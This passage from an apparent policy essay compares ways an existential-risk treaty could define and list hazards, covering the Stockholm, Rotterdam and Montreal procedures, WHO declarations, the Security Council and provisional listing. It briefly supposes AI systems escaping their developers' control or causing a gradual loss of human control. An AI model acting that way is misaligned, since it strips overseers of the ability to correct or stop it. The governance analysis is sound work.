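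A treaty on existential risk could likewise use a general definition for its main duty and lists for routine inspections. However, the definition could not be based on purpose. An asteroid has no purpose, a laboratory that accidentally releases a pathogen may have been developing a vaccine, and the developers of superintelligent AI generally intend to benefit people. A definition based on purpose would exclude all three risks, so the treaty would have to refer to possible effects instead.

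### What lists have missed

The UN briefing *Hazards with Escalation Potential* tested a list of 302 hazards that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council had compiled for disaster planners. Stauffer and colleagues asked specialists which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. Using 254 responses, they ranked each hazard by the share of people giving an opinion who thought it could. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, compared with 38 of 77 (49%) for flash floods.

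The ten hazards with the highest agreement were:

- gases and fine particles from volcanic eruptions
- pandemics that kill large numbers of people
- microbes that resist drugs
- blooms of harmful algae
- nuclear weapons and the winter they could cause
- radioactive materials
- breakdowns in infrastructure, such as communication networks
- failures of the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices connected to the internet
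- wars between states
- damage that wars do to the environment

Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue had no entry for climate change or AI. It had 60 entries for weather and water, including floods, and climate change makes many of these hazards worse. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that people noticed the two gaps because climate change and AI each group many hazards together or are still emerging. A list of separate, familiar events can easily omit dangers of either kind.

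The ten hazards would themselves make a poor treaty list. They include toxic algae but not asteroid impacts, although the catalogue had entries for meteorites and near-Earth objects. The team dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, which may explain the omission. In any case, a ranking by agreement measures how many respondents shared an opinion, so a danger that only a few astronomers understand can rank low.

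A better use of the survey is to look for features that the worst hazards share and that could serve as criteria for recognising new ones. Stauffer and colleagues identify ten, including exponential growth, worldwide scope, irreversible changes to society and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. No treaty could require all ten, because one is a technological origin, which would exclude volcanoes. Several others would also fit a financial crisis. The most promising criteria are worldwide scope, irreversibility and the ability to overwhelm emergency services, since they concern the scale of the harm and apply equally to natural and human-made hazards.

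Mirror bacteria show how suddenly a list can become outdated. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards making mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating these organisms. A list completed that November would almost certainly have omitted mirror bacteria. An entry for "engineered pathogens" might have covered them, but a laboratory could have replied that it had not engineered its bacterium to infect anyone. The danger would come from immune systems failing to recognise the bacterium.

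Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, make a more fundamental objection, which is that any list of hazards describes only part of the risk. They borrow a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is the extent to which a hazard can reach it. An earthquake kills few people if the buildings can withstand it or if nobody lives nearby. A crop disease would be a nuisance in a world with varied diets, but it could cause a global famine if most people depended on a few nearly identical crops. Considered alone, the disease would not look serious enough to include in a treaty's list of risks.

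Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for a constant supply of food. Others result from a failure to act, such as having no defence against asteroids, or from careless choices, such as running every power grid in the same fragile way. A few are deliberate, as when a nuclear state plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack and accepts a higher risk of accidental war to strengthen deterrence.

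The causes of existential risk can also interact. AI surveillance might help stop a terrorist from making a pathogen, but the same tools could strengthen a totalitarian government or reveal the location of another country's hidden nuclear missiles. Under a list with separate entries for pandemics, dictatorship and nuclear war, a different committee would handle each effect.

The argument is a persuasive warning against drafting only in terms of dramatic events. Liu and colleagues give examples but do not measure how much of the total risk comes from vulnerabilities, and they accept that only prevention would help against some extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet. Their formula also creates the same difficulty for a general definition as for a list, because a treaty that covered everything that might combine with something else to cause a catastrophe would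 cover most government policy. A drafter could limit the definition to hazards, "alone or in combination", and deal with vulnerabilities through separate duties, such as keeping food reserves and backup power.

### Examples followed by a catch-all

Drafters often try to get the benefits of both approaches by listing examples and adding a residual clause for similar things. Courts tend to read these clauses narrowly. Under the principle of *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), general words at the end of a list cover only things that resemble the listed ones.

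In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had told his crew to throw undersized fish overboard so that inspectors could not use them as evidence. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". The US Supreme Court ruled in his favour by five votes to four, even though a fish is a tangible object. The justices behind the leading opinion reasoned that "tangible object", coming after "record" and "document", covered only objects used to store information.

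International criminal judges are also cautious about general clauses. The Rome Statute's list of crimes against humanity ends with "other inhumane acts of a similar character". In a 2012 decision about violence in Kenya, judges of the International Criminal Court held that this clause should be interpreted conservatively. Criminal law is interpreted more strictly than most treaty law, but any government that wanted to avoid a duty could make the same argument from context.

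A treaty might cover "nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and other catastrophes". All three examples are sudden and kill many people, so a state could argue that a gradual loss of control to AI that killed no one was not of the same kind, even if it was permanent. The drafter can reduce this danger by choosing more varied examples, or by putting the general definition first and stating that the examples do not limit it. The health regulations avoid the problem by expressly including events that involve unlisted diseases.

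Another solution is to specify how a new item must resemble the listed ones. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Under this definition, an interpreter must compare effects and cannot exclude a weapon just because it works differently. A clause on existential risk could likewise cover any hazard "comparable in the scale and permanence of its possible harm".

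### Criteria with a list attached

The health regulations and the Chemical Weapons Convention use a stronger combination, in which the list and the criteria have different legal effects. The duty applies to a listed hazard without further proof, and to any other hazard once someone shows that it meets the criteria. A treaty could require states to report any risk that met its general definition but allow inspections only for named hazards, such as work on specified pathogens or AI training above a stated amount of compute. Hesitant governments would then know the limits of the most intrusive powers before they joined.

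The European Union uses a similar combination for AI. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) for the most advanced models. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who sign it must always assess four named risks:

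- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for risks that are not on the recognised list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how a developer compiles its own list from broad types of risk, including risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The developer must do this for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and assess it again.

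Every developer has to consider at least the four named risks, so none can claim to have overlooked biological weapons. The duty to look for other risks is weaker, because a company that finds one might have to delay its own product. Under a treaty, a government would have a similar conflict of interest over its own laboratories. The search would be more credible if other parties or independent scientists could propose risks that the government had to assess.

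The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so even a broad duty to look for new risks depends on someone recognising them first. A company could hardly have been required to assess mirror bacteria, for example, before scientists had described the danger.

### Lists from 1970, 2000 and 2020

If governments had agreed on a list of existential risks in the past, it would have reflected what scientists and officials feared at the time. The table gives a plausible reconstruction, though some entries are partly guesswork.

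| Danger recognised today | List from 1970 | List from 2000 | List from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered pathogens | As weapons only | Yes | Yes |
| Large asteroid | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme climate change | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden loss of control to AI | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Gradual loss of control to AI | No | No | Possibly |
| Mirror bacteria | No | No | No |

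In 1970 diplomats were already negotiating over biological weapons, but the first genetic engineering experiments were still a few years away. The theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs appeared only in 1980. By 2000 the UN climate convention was in force and NASA was searching for large asteroids. Some technologists were warning about intelligent machines, but few governments took them seriously.

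The 2020 column may include risks that officials would not have listed that year. Researchers such as Ord had AI near the top of their lists, but officials were slower to recognise it. The UN catalogue of 302 hazards dates from about the same time, and a treaty that adopted it would have omitted both AI and climate change.

Old lists would also have included dangers that now look much smaller. A list from 1970 might well have included population growth, since a 1968 bestseller had predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. A treaty based on that list could have required governments to limit births. A list from 2000 might have included "grey goo", self-copying nanomachines that consume the living world. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, later argued that nanotechnology would not need such machines.

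A general definition would let the treaty apply to each of these dangers as soon as the evidence was good enough, without a new negotiation. The health regulations took ten years to revise and another two to come into force. When scientists warned about mirror bacteria in 2024, they thought that building them was probably at least a decade away, so a revision at that pace could have used up all the time available. However, a general definition would not have revealed any of these dangers earlier. In 1970 nobody would have applied one to mirror bacteria, and in 2000 a claim that AI was an existential risk might have failed any serious test of likelihood.

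## Who may recognise a new risk, and how

Someone must have the power to add new risks to a closed list, or to decide that a new danger meets a general definition. Governments are wary of granting either power because they would be consenting in advance to duties that someone else will define, for a hazard that nobody can yet identify.

Many treaties make exceptions to the usual rule that an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. Their procedures differ in who decides, by what majority, how long the decision takes and whether a state that disagrees can opt out.

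National law also limits what a government can promise. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, had decided how much of the pesticide methyl bromide the United States could still produce and use. In 2006 a US appeals court held that US judges could not enforce that decision as law. It reasoned that enforcing it would let an international body make American law without Congress, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

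### Ordinary amendment

The 2001 Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that last for years and travel long distances, has a typical procedure for changing its main text. Article 21, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), sets out the steps:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the next conference of the parties.
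2. The conference adopts it by consensus or, as a last resort, by three quarters of the parties present and voting.
3. Governments take the amendment home to ratify. It enters into force 90 days after three quarters of the parties have done so, and only for those that have.

The convention has 186 parties, so an amendment needs 140 ratifications. A state that dislikes the change can avoid being bound by not ratifying it. This procedure protects consent better than any other, but it is slow. Villalobos and Maas warn in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a single detailed treaty on AI could fix the rules for decades because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

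### How the Stockholm Convention adds a chemical

The convention keeps its list of chemicals in annexes, which the parties can change more easily. The Stockholm Convention's *Overview and Mandate* describes the process from proposal to decision:

1. A party proposes a chemical and supplies evidence that it meets the screening criteria. It must persist in the environment, build up in living things, travel far from its source and cause harm. A half-life of more than two months in water, for example, counts as persistence.
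2. A review committee of 31 experts, whom governments nominate, checks the evidence against the criteria.
3. The committee writes a risk profile and decides whether the likely harm warrants global action.
4. It then assesses the possible controls, including their social and economic effects, and recommends whether to list the chemical.
5. The conference of the parties makes the final decision, by consensus or a three-quarters vote.

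After the conference, the United Nations notifies every party of the change. Each has a year to opt out, and the listing then binds the rest.

The experts also try to reach consensus, but two thirds of them can decide as a last resort. They voted on the insecticide endosulfan at every stage, and the conference listed it in 2011. The conference can also revive a proposal that the experts have rejected twice. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page, changing the criteria themselves requires consensus, and no party can opt out of the change. An existential risk treaty could copy this arrangement, so that adding a hazard would be fairly routine but changing the test for what counts as one would require consensus.

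The Stockholm Convention began with 12 chemicals and now lists 37. The conference added the other 25 between 2009 and 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025), the conference has listed every chemical the committee recommended.

Adding a chemical to the list takes years. The committee found in January 2022 that the insecticide chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria. It then postponed the risk profile for a year because some members doubted how severe the harm was, and recommended a listing in September 2024. The conference agreed in May 2025, but the one-year period for opting out starts only when the official notice is sent. For earlier listings, that notice came five months after the 2022 conference and nine months after the 2023 one, according to records in the United Nations Treaty Collection. At that pace, the chlorpyrifos listing would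 become binding about five years after the committee's screening decision. The committee reviewed short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, for ten years before recommending that they be listed.

Some large countries are not bound even then. The convention lets a state declare, when it joins, that a new listing will bind it only if it ratifies that listing. The University of Oregon's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention* names 20 countries that have done so, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia. The United States has not joined the convention.

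Parties can also weaken a listing with exemptions. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* (2025) reports that the exemptions for chlorpyrifos grew from seven to 22 during the negotiations. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that at the review committee's next meeting, one member said several countries had obtained exemptions the experts never considered, partly because some industries, such as defence, had not supplied information. Defence ministries would probably be at least as secretive about pathogens or AI.

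Opt-outs and exemptions do limited damage in a treaty on pollutants, because a pollutant's harm depends roughly on how much of it the world releases. If the countries that make 90% of a pesticide stop making it, most of the problem disappears. But one laboratory could release a pathogen that spreads everywhere, so a ban that bound 90% of laboratories might leave much of the risk in place.

### Lists that one country can block

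The Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, shows how a consensus rule can block additions to a list. Its duties are much lighter than a ban. Exporters must share information about a listed chemical, and each importing country decides whether to accept it. The parties agree that chrysotile asbestos meets all the criteria for listing. Yet even with these lighter duties, they have failed for years to list it, although a party first proposed doing so in 2006, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022).

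In May 2025, days after governments agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, they failed to list it under the Rotterdam Convention. The meetings were held jointly, with many of the same delegates in the same building, according to IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*. Voting rules probably explain much of the difference, because a Rotterdam listing requires consensus, while a Stockholm listing can pass by a three-quarters vote. If each of Rotterdam's 167 parties had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹⁶⁷, or about 19%, whereas a three-quarters vote would almost certainly pass.

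In 2023, a group of parties tried to get around the problem by proposing a new annex for blocked chemicals, which would have applied only to countries that ratified it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. States can add a faster opt-out procedure later, as the parties to a separate 1998 protocol on persistent pollutants did, but the amended protocol (UK government, 2024) applies that procedure only to parties that have accepted it. A drafter should therefore include the faster procedure from the start.

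### Ozone limits and nerve agents

The Montreal Protocol has separate procedures for tightening a limit and for adding a substance. The parties can "adjust" the limits on substances already controlled. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The change binds every party six months after the official notice, and a state can avoid it only by withdrawing from the protocol. In 2007 the parties used this power to bring forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons by ten years.

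Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many ozone-damaging chemicals, do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Small island states first proposed controlling them in 2009, and the parties adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. It took effect in January 2019 under a special rule that reduced the number of ratifications required to 20. The United States ratified it in 2022, 13 years after the first proposal.

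An AI treaty could make the same division. A majority could lower a compute limit that every party had already accepted in principle, while a rule on another technology would need fresh consent. Governments would find this easier to accept than Wilson's proposal to let a majority add whole technologies, but the treaty would be slow to cover anything new.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows faster changes to its schedules of chemicals if they are technical or administrative. A party sends a proposal to the head of the organisation that runs the convention. An executive council of 41 states then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends approval and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if necessary. The change binds every party 180 days after notice of approval, and none can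 opt out. The whole process can take about a year.

The parties used it for the first time after the Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries that October, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, submitted a rival proposal the following month. The conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and the new entries took effect in June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal.

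Agreeing to list Novichok agents was easier than agreement would be for most existential risks. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned any use of them as weapons, so listing them mainly added duties to declare and inspect. They also have almost no commercial use, whereas thousands of farmers wanted the pesticide chlorpyrifos. Advanced AI already has many commercial users, so it is closer to chlorpyrifos, while mirror bacteria, which nobody has made or sells, are closer to Novichoks.

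### A finding by one official

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, with advice from a committee of experts. In January 2020 the committee split over Covid-19 and asked for more information. It met again a week later, and the Director-General declared an emergency the same day. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although more committee members opposed it (nine) than supported it (six).

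Under the 2024 amendments, which took effect for most parties in September 2025, the Director-General must also decide whether an emergency is a "pandemic emergency", the higher alert level. The Director-General can make either declaration without a vote of governments.

States tolerate the WHO Director-General's power to declare an emergency because it barely constrains them. The Director-General's recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless renewed. In early 2020 many governments closed their borders to travellers from China against WHO's advice. The power also doesn't guarantee a quick declaration. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until August, when the disease had killed almost a thousand people in West Africa.

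If a treaty made the Director-General's declaration trigger inspections or a halt to research, governments would fight over the appointment and put pressure on whoever got it. A single official is therefore better suited to raising an alarm than to imposing such measures. MIRI's draft agreement allows its director-general to do more in an emergency, but only temporarily.

### The Security Council

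The UN Security Council can already impose binding duties on every UN member. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it decides whether there is a threat to international peace, and it can then order sanctions or authorise force. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Duties under the Charter prevail over duties under other treaties, so states without a veto cannot opt out.

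The Council has used this power on general dangers as well as particular wars. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. In April 2004, Resolution 1540 required them to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council did not have to wait for a treaty in either case. Several governments complained in 2004 that the Council's fifteen members were making law for all other states.

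The UN Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and the Security Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in Africa such a threat, though it imposed no sanctions. The Council could therefore treat an engineered pathogen or an escaped AI system as a threat without a definition of existential risk.

The veto can stop the Security Council from acting. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution on climate change and security that twelve members supported. The permanent members are the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and they include the two leading developers of AI, the United States and China. The Council might act quickly against a terrorist group with a dangerous pathogen, but it would be very unlikely to act against an American or Chinese AI project. The parties to a treaty could ask the Council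 to respond to findings made under it, but the treaty should have its own procedure for when the Council is blocked.

### Framework conventions and protocols

States can join a framework convention without agreeing to detailed rules in advance, then negotiate a protocol for each danger as it becomes clearer. Villalobos and Maas think this approach could bring rival blocs into one system on AI and would let states wait for better evidence before writing specific rules.

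A protocol or later agreement can take effect long after the convention it builds on. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. Two protocols to the biodiversity convention took effect 10 and 21 years after it, while the Montreal Protocol followed the ozone convention by only four months. These gaps overstate how long an agreement takes, since governments did not begin negotiating the Paris Agreement until 17 years after the climate convention took effect. Measured from the decision to negotiate, the Paris Agreement took about five years to take effect and the Kyoto Protocol about ten.

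Villalobos and Maas suggest a hybrid convention, with detailed duties where states already agree and a list of further protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. A deadline would put the subject on the agenda but could not produce agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament since 1970, and they have still not achieved it. States can also refuse to join a protocol, and those with the most dangerous laboratories have the most reason to refuse.

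Cass-Beggs and Clare propose reducing the delay by making a first protocol, on AI safety, an early priority for negotiation. The protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules, and those at the second level would need a licence. Systems at the third level could exist only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could develop systems at the fourth level, where the risk is unacceptable, until adequate safeguards were available.

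A council would take the main political decisions and a commission would give scientific advice. A type of system could move to a stricter level without another treaty if new evidence showed that it was more dangerous than people had thought. The protocol would handle new dangers from AI quickly, but a new danger from biology would need its own protocol.

### Responses agreed before the event

Governments can also agree in advance on how to respond if a specified event occurs. These agreements are sometimes called tail risk treaties, after the "tail" of a probability curve, where rare, extreme events lie. They work somewhat like insurance. Governments can more easily promise an expensive response while it is unlikely to be needed and nobody knows which country will have to pay for it.

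The members of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty agreed that an armed attack on one would count as an attack on all, and they invoked this clause within about a day of the September 2001 attacks. The treaty is less specific about the response than about the trigger, because each member chooses the action it considers necessary.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, whose text governments adopted in May 2025, is more specific about the response. Once the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would have to offer WHO a target of 20% of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, at least half of it as a donation. Writing the contracts in advance would avoid months of bargaining during a pandemic. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would similarly commit states to a pause before anyone knew whose model would fail its tests.

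The promise has two serious weaknesses. Governments may break it when the event arrives, as several did in 2020 when they blocked exports of masks and medicines. The drafter must also imagine the event in advance. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends specifying the extreme outcomes of a new technology first and then using scenarios to plan for them. That would help with dangers people have already discussed, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, but a scenario exercise in 2020 would probably have missed mirror bacteria.

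A trigger that describes an effect can cover more risks than one that names a technology. "A self-replicating organism against which people have no effective immune defence" would cover mirror bacteria, even if its drafters had an engineered virus in mind. It might also cover some existing viruses, so the experts applying it would still need judgement.

### Mirror bacteria under each procedure

Suppose a treaty with one of these procedures had been in force in December 2024, when scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria, and that in January 2025 a government had proposed a ban on making them. The table uses the cases above to estimate how long it would have taken to create a binding duty.

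| Procedure | Who decides | Time to a binding duty | Can a state escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment, as for HFCs | The conference, then each government | 10 to 13 years | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Listing with an opt-out, as for pollutants | Experts, then three quarters of states | About 5 years | Yes, within a year of the notice |
| Technical change, as for Novichok | A council, then the full conference if anyone objects | 1 to 2 years | Only by leaving the treaty |
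| Adjustment, as for ozone limits | Two thirds of states, with majorities in both groups | 1 to 2 years, if an existing entry already covers them | Only by leaving the treaty |
| WHO declaration | The Director-General | Days for a declaration, but no binding duty | Yes, by ignoring the advice |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Weeks to months, or never | Only permanent members, by veto |
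| New protocol to a framework convention | The states that negotiate it | 5 to 10 years | Yes, by not joining |
| Response agreed in advance | Whoever makes the finding | Days, if the trigger covers them | Only by leaving the treaty |

The scientists thought that building mirror bacteria was probably at least ten years away. An amendment might have come too late, but a listing with an opt-out would have left about five years to spare. If the danger had been two years away, only procedures faster than both would have helped.

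Another problem with the WHO procedure is that it depends on an "event", which the health regulations define as a case of disease or an occurrence that could lead to disease. A warning in a journal would probably not qualify. A laboratory's announcement that it had made a living mirror cell might qualify, but by then it would be too late to ban making one.

Even a fast procedure can stall when members disagree about the evidence. In October 2025 the Stockholm committee could not agree on a large group of brominated chemicals related to dioxins, and it postponed its decision. The group has up to about 4,200 variants, and scientists have tested few of them, so the draft risk profile inferred the toxicity of some from similar chemicals. Members from India, China and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, others pointed out that the convention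 does not allow a lack of full certainty to block a proposal.

All the evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is indirect, because nobody has made any. If three experts could delay a decision about chemicals that laboratories have already found in food, they could do the same with an organism that does not exist. A treaty on existential risk should therefore state that models and evidence from similar hazards can be enough to recognise a risk, particularly where a direct test would be dangerous.

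### Experts, states or both

**A qualified majority of experts** could recognise a new risk within months, an option Kohler's proposal leaves open. Scientists can meet at short notice and judge whether a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system. They also have less reason than diplomats to trade their votes for concessions on unrelated issues such as fisheries. A two-thirds rule would stop one or two members from blocking a decision.

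Whether a risk justifies a burden is partly a political question, and experts have no special authority over it. They also aren't always independent of the governments that appoint them. At the 2025 Stockholm meeting, the committee member from China and a Chinese government observer raised similar objections to the use of indirect evidence. The member may have honestly agreed with the government, but outsiders could not tell. On AI, groups of forecasters have differed more than a hundredfold on the chance of catastrophe, so a panel's majority view might depend on who chose its members. Governments would be unlikely to let such a panel halt their largest technology companies.

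**A qualified majority of states** has a better claim to bind the others, and the governments that vote for a duty are more likely to carry it out. The 1961 treaty on narcotic drugs is a strong precedent. WHO's experts recommend a change, a commission of 53 states votes on it, and the result binds all of the treaty's parties as soon as they receive notice. In December 2020 the commission removed cannabis from the strictest schedule by 27 votes to 25. A party can ask another UN body to review such a decision, but it cannot opt out.

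Counting states equally is a problem because they differ so much in size and capability. Two thirds of the UN's members could represent less than a tenth of the world's people and have no advanced AI companies. If they outvoted the United States and China, both could withdraw. Under the Stockholm Convention, for example, a party can leave with a year's notice once it has belonged for three years.

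The ozone treaty's double majority suggests a solution. A decision could require two thirds of all the parties, including a majority of those with the relevant laboratories or companies. A single country could then block a decision only if the second group had one or two members, and for the most advanced AI it might have two.

**Provisional listing** would combine the two. Experts could add a hazard at once, but the listing would lapse unless states confirmed it by a set date. US drug law is similar. In February 2018 the government banned a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for two years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. This let officials act before dealers changed the formula again, while elected politicians made the final decision.

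The main advantage of provisional listing is that it can restrict hazardous work before governments reach a final decision. Under most of the other procedures, a laboratory can carry on until they do. A provisional listing of mirror bacteria in early 2025 could have required laboratories to report related work and prohibited the final step of assembling a living cell. The burden would have been small, because nobody could yet take that step.

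The same power would be much harder to justify for AI. A provisional halt to large training runs could cost companies billions of dollars within months, and they could not recover the lost time if the halt were later voted down. Companies might also rush to finish a project before the experts met. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* warns that people may respond to regulation by evading it or organising against it. Experts should therefore be able to impose only duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as reporting, preserving records and pausing a specified dangerous step. States would have to approve any more burdensome duties.

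A listing that lasted twelve months could expire before governments had a chance to vote, because the Stockholm conference normally meets every two years. The treaty could extend each listing to the end of the next regular conference, or require a special session. It should also prevent the experts from renewing an expired listing without new evidence, since they could otherwise renew it indefinitely.

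Whether a listing stands or lapses by default matters as much as the majority required to change that. If 186 parties vote and confirmation takes three quarters of them, 47 states can make a listing lapse. If the listing stands unless three quarters reject it, its opponents need 140 votes. Governments might accept the second rule for a duty to report, but few would accept it for inspections or a ban on research, because it would let experts bind most of the world against its wishes.

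## How a broad definition could be abused

In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Using the term this loosely does little harm at a press conference, but if a treaty let states coerce one another over existential threats, a government could cite inequality to justify interfering with another country's tax policy.

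### Width and power

The danger depends on how much a definition covers and on what it allows people to do. Suppose a panel wrongly finds that a country's research programme is an existential risk. If the only consequence is a report to other governments, the mistake wastes some officials' time. An inspection could expose the country's trade or military secrets. Sanctions or armed force could kill people and, if used between nuclear powers, could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

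Even reporting has some risk. A detailed report on a pathogen may help someone make it, and governments may overreact to an alert, as some did when they closed borders against WHO's advice in 2020. The parties could also attach sanctions to the definition years later without debating again how broad it should be. Drafters who choose a broad definition for reporting should therefore state that it applies only to that duty.

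### Humanity as something to secure

Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that treating humanity's survival as a security matter could justify surveillance and concentrate power. They were responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had proposed "existential security" as a framework for policy. Sears relied on securitisation theory, which holds that leaders can justify exceptional measures by persuading people that the survival of something they value is threatened. The theory has usually been applied to states, but Sears applied it to humanity.

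Somebody has to speak for humanity, and because there is no world electorate, the job would probably go to the states and experts that already have the most influence. Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and point out that people have committed violence in the name of humanity and civilisation.

They also distinguish a threat, which has a direct route to harm, from a risk, which may only make harm possible. An army massing on a border is a threat. Almost any advanced laboratory or data centre could be a risk, so a security policy against risks has no obvious limit. Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they think leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing", a concern that Cremer and Kemp share. Bostrom, however, was considering only what might be necessary if a future technology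 let small groups destroy civilisation.

Hobson and Corry make a conceptual argument and give no case in which a finding of existential risk led to abuse. No government has yet had a treaty power of this kind to misuse. Hobson and Corry's distinction is still useful to a treaty drafter, who could require reports on risks but reserve coercion for threats with an identified route to catastrophe.

A narrower definition would not prevent abuse by itself. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, criticises "threat inflation" and would reserve the word "existential" for dangers to humanity's continued existence. He cites a 2023 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, which suggested that governments should be willing to bomb data centres. But Yudkowsky was writing about human extinction, which fits Thierer's narrower definition. An extinction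 threshold limits which dangers people can invoke, but those that meet it are so grave that almost any measure can seem justified.

Denying everyone emergency authority is dangerous too, because governments may lose the chance to stop an outbreak while they consult. In the United Nations policy brief *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), Guterres argued that the world had responded to Covid-19 with too little coordination and that no single agency had the job of bringing everyone together. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’*, Day (2024) adds that powerful interests can block the action needed to prevent catastrophic climate change.

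This reply is convincing for fast disasters, but it justifies only the authority needed to act quickly. A government can close a leaking laboratory without monitoring every citizen. Authority also doesn't guarantee speed. WHO had the power to declare Ebola an international emergency in 2014, but did so late.

### The Emergency Platform

In his policy brief, Guterres asked the UN General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" whenever a "complex global shock" occurred. He defined such a shock as an event that severely disrupts life for "a significant proportion of the global population" and has secondary effects in several sectors. His examples were Covid-19 and the rise in living costs in 2022. He also listed possible future shocks, including pandemics, cyberattacks, events in outer space and "unforeseen risks".

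This threshold is far lower than the one for existential risk, since it requires neither deaths nor permanent harm. It is also easy to stretch. Guterres excluded regional disasters without global consequences, but Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen, writing about the proposal, gave the earthquakes in Syria and Türkiye as an example of a complex shock.

The platform would have been a set of procedures, with no permanent staff. The Secretary-General would have decided when to convene it, after consulting the president of the General Assembly, affected governments and relevant agencies, and where appropriate the president of the Security Council. He would have considered the severity, reach and complexity of the crisis, and whether existing bodies could cope. The platform could then have brought together governments, development banks, companies and scientists, and pressed them to make commitments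 and keep them. It would have had no power to enter a country or impose sanctions. Guterres proposed that each platform start with a fixed period, which the Secretary-General could extend, and his proposal set no limit on extensions.

Most governments liked the idea, according to Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, but the debate also produced many objections:

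- The threshold might be reached only when rich countries suffered. Debt crises that mainly hurt poorer countries might not count.
- Guterres had deliberately avoided numerical criteria. Some critics wanted fixed ones, to keep politics out of the decision.
- Several developing countries insisted that the platform respect sovereignty and stay out of states' internal affairs.
- The Secretary-General could already convene people, so a new procedure might add bureaucracy or even weaken his role.
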